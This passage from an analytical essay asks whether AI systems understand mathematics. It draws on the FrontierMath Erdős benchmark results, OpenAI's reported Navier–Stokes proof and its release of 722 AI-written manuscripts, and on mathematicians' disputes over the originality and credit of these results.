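Both results were new, so Ruthenis's stricter claim implies that even the 2023 system had general intelligence, which he surely wouldn't accept. He could say that the loop found the cap set and the model only supplied variations. That describes FunSearch reasonably well, but it means a novel result alone proves less than he suggested. A list of 593 points also doesn't explain why the balls fit.

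### Sixty-eight open problems

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve need a score to improve. But most open problems in mathematics require a proof of a general statement, and a half-finished proof has no obvious score. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids this difficulty by requiring proofs written for Lean, a proof-checking program.

Paul Erdős was a 20th-century mathematician famous for posing problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects them, picked 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a human's solution would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. He thought a solution would very probably contain important new ideas, though he allowed that some problems might turn out to be surprisingly simple.

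Using open problems avoids mistaking a retrieved solution for a new one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* recounts that in October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions in the literature.

The harness gives each model a command line, Python, algebra software, Lean, persistent memory, a to-do list and an offline copy of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no hints about individual problems. The model can also hand parts of the work to copies of itself. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

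GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. These scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, since a model can have a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean. Astra solved five with further attempts and larger budgets, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Subject of the conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of the cheapest success |
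| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 |
| Networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 |
| Prime factors of sums of two numbers | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 |
| Trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| Growth rates of networks that avoid a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

On a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom count three different arguments among the six disproofs in the second row, and three among the four proofs in the third. This variety is evidence against the possibility that Astra found the proofs by luck or remembered one from its training text.

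### A short proof about trees

The fourth problem in the table is the Erdős–Sós conjecture of 1962, which can be described in terms of a network of friends. A tree is a pattern of friendships that connects people without forming any loops. The conjecture is that if people in the network have more than k − 2 friends on average, the network contains every possible tree of k people. For k = 4, an average above two guarantees both a chain of four people and a person with three friends.

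Astra's proof, in Adamczewski and Bloom's summary, goes like this:

1. Line up the n people in every possible order, and in each line count the first person's friends. Each person comes first in (n − 1)! of the lines, and the numbers of friends add up to 2m, so the total is 2m(n − 1)!.
2. Choose a tree T with k people. Some of the friends counted in step 1 stand far enough back that the people from the front of the line up to that friend include a copy of T with the first person at its root. Let C(T) be the number of times this happens over all the lines. An inductive argument shows that the total from step 1 is at most C(T) + (k − 2)n!.
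3. If the network doesn't contain T, then C(T) = 0, so 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!. Dividing by n! gives 2m/n ≤ k − 2. A network without T therefore has an average of at most k − 2 friends, which proves the conjecture.

Adamczewski and Bloom call the proof "surprisingly short and elegant". Counting over all possible orders is an old technique, but the prover also had to think of C(T) and the inequality in step 2, neither of which appears in the conjecture. Step 2 looks like a lemma whose statement was much harder to find than to prove. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, says this is often true of the crucial lemmas in his own work.

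The definition of C(T) helped solve a famous problem. It would be the kind of new concept the skeptic had in mind if it also helped with anything else, but it's too early to know whether it will.

The work on the first problem in the table was divided differently. Astra got the result and a person found a better way to think about it, as with the symmetry in FunSearch's program. All the subsets of {1, 2, 4, 8} have different sums, and so do those of {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that in any set of n positive integers with this property, the largest must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction got the largest number down to about 22% of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that it can be made smaller than any fixed fraction. Astra's proof uses a sequence of matrices. While trying to understand it, Bloom rewrote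 it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points, and found this much more natural.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians didn't know whether the equations allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for the answer. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* announced a proof that the equations do allow this.

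The proof covers the versions of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The fluid starts at rest and forms a vortex that spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up while its total energy stays finite. By OpenAI's account, the work went as follows:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. They gave all the open prize problems, in different versions, to separate groups of agents running on an unreleased model, along with some easier questions.
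2. Nearly 100 agents settled one of the easier questions in about 50 hours. They proved that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down even without an outside force.
3. Staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems. They moved agents to it and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
4. They used the Codex program to collect useful findings from each group and pass them on to the others. When a further trained version of the model became available, they switched to it.
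5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof some 88 hours after the start. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write and check it in Lean.

In this account, people made several important decisions about where to search, and the agents supplied the mathematics. Because of the switch in step 4, the work also wasn't done purely by a model with fixed weights working from notes, though OpenAI doesn't suggest that the extra training was on this problem. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates that the computing cost six to ten million dollars. Even the lower figure would pay for 20,000 attempts at Epoch's limit of $300 each.

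The origin of the ideas is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on closely related problems, partly with OpenAI's chatbot. Buckmaster told NPR that he believes OpenAI was tipped off to their approach. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw their work before its release, but says it can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. It also points out that the proofs differ significantly. If the approach came from Buckmaster and Alpöge, the agents would deserve less credit for the ideas.

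Mathematicians appear to agree that the proof is correct because the Lean code compiled as expected, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR. In September, the Clay Mathematics Institute hadn't accepted the proof, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The institute's rules require at least two years between publication and a prize, so this isn't a rejection. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

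James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof's 166 pages. Gómez-Serrano complained that the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting, but said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much".

A system that understood its proof should be able to answer Gómez-Serrano's questions, since explaining the reasons is on Hills's list. But a badly written paper doesn't show that the system couldn't answer them. OpenAI set the agents to find a proof, and many good mathematicians write unreadable first drafts. To find out, someone would have to ask the system which step carries the main idea, or what would go wrong if the outside force were removed. OpenAI hadn't released the model, so mathematicians outside the company couldn't run this test.

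### Seven hundred manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, in International Business Times, reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. The manuscripts include claimed proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and of a weak version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers.

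Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao's complaint about earlier announcements of this kind, "Successes are announced and failures are not." This release is better because OpenAI gave the number of problems. If each group answers one problem, the published results cover about 9% of them. That isn't a success rate, because the company also left out correct results that it considered minor. It didn't publish its prompts either, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance they contained. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure. The exceptions included the result on the Riemann hypothesis, whose write-up people had edited for readability.

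Much of the release remained unchecked. About 42% of the main results have a Lean version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that, the day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one of them and revised 14 others to fix proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. The mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release haven't endorsed the results.

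A correct Lean proof shows only that the formal statement is true. People still have to check whether that statement means what the authors claim and whether anyone had already proved it.

The release had a clear effect on Bloom's list. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved, many of them by OpenAI's manuscripts. Epoch includes solutions from any source, with or without AI, so the figure isn't comparable with Astra's two under a fixed budget. Bloom had said beforehand that solutions to these problems would probably contain important new ideas. If he was right, models have had such ideas several times, but experts have to read the proofs to find out.

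### Whether the ideas are new

Mathematicians have studied some results from August more closely. OpenAI published ten of them, all with Lean proofs. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) reports that these proofs left no step unproven.

In one of the ten, the model settled whether every group is sofic by proving that some group is not. A group is a set of objects that combine according to certain rules, and it is sofic if simpler groups can approximate it in a particular way. In Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge says the result stunned him at first. He and his colleagues then found that its key step combined ideas from two papers, published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, nevertheless called the result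 "creative and at the same time elementary".

Another result concerns how tightly balls can fill a box in 1,000 or more dimensions. Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University said that the proof depends on an argument he and a collaborator published in 2016, and that the paper presented that argument without credit. The magazine concludes that the model's strength was in patiently fitting existing pieces together rather than in making any profound leap.

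Both complaints are about credit as well as originality. They justify caution about the word "breakthrough", but not the conclusion that the system understood nothing. The two ideas had been in print for seven years without anyone combining them in this way, and an expert who knew one of them well found the combination creative. Adamczewski and Bloom remark that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famously hard problem may need only a small change that everybody had missed. The parity argument gives us a reason to count this as understanding in a scaffolded model if we count it as understanding in people.

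There is less evidence that models produce new concepts. None of these mathematicians credits a model with a definition that others have since adopted. The closest claim is in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which says that a disproof by one of its models in May had already inspired further work. That work would be a good place to look for concepts borrowed from the disproof, but OpenAI is not a neutral judge of its models' influence. Most of the results are also only weeks or months old, and mathematicians can take years to adopt a new definition.

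### Research without a proof checker

In mathematics the question is usually clear and a computer can check the answer. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and others, July 2026) examined work that has neither advantage. The agents received questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

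This study is small, with only two cases, and its judges had already answered the questions their own way, but it fits the rest of the evidence. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and the Lean proofs all had a reliable check that could reject bad ideas, while the agents in this study had to judge for themselves which experiments would be convincing. If they failed at that judgment, we can't use a high score on problems with a proof checker to predict how well the same systems would do in a new field that nobody has yet made precise.

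The same applies to choosing questions. Erdős was as famous for his questions as for his theorems. People posed every problem on Bloom's list, so a system could solve all 68 without ever identifying a question worth asking.

### What follows from a discovery, and from the lack of one

A search can find a result that nobody involved understands. FunSearch might have produced its cap set from a million random changes to a program, with the evaluator keeping the good ones. Researchers can test this by replacing the model with a program that makes random changes. If that program did as well, the model would have added nothing. If it did far worse, the model's knowledge of programming and mathematics would have contributed something, though perhaps only by making plausible changes more common.

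Blind search is a poor explanation for some of Astra's proofs. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, using three different arguments, for as little as $47. A system that does this can reliably find arguments that work in the subject. This is good evidence of understanding within combinatorics and number theory, which Astra's training text covered at length, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same in a subject with unfamiliar basic concepts.

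Models' failure to found a field is even weaker evidence that they lack general understanding. As with inventing coordinates, most people would fail this test, including most mathematicians. Many mathematicians spend their careers proving theorems with definitions they learned as students. They show their generality in other ways, such as when a number theorist takes up biology in middle age and becomes good at it.

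So Ruthenis's test is too demanding in one form and too easy in the other. If he treats the proofs of 2026 as mere variations on known results, he could name conjectures from Bloom's list whose proofs he would not treat that way. At the end of October, 51 conjectures on the list were still open.

The skeptic's test requires something between a new theorem and a new field. Researchers could give one copy of a model a set of related open problems and ask it to write down any definitions it found useful. One fresh copy would then attempt further problems with those definitions, while another attempted the same problems with only the first copy's theorems. If the copy with the definitions solved more problems at the same cost, the first copy would have written down a useful concept, even if no mathematician had adopted it yet.
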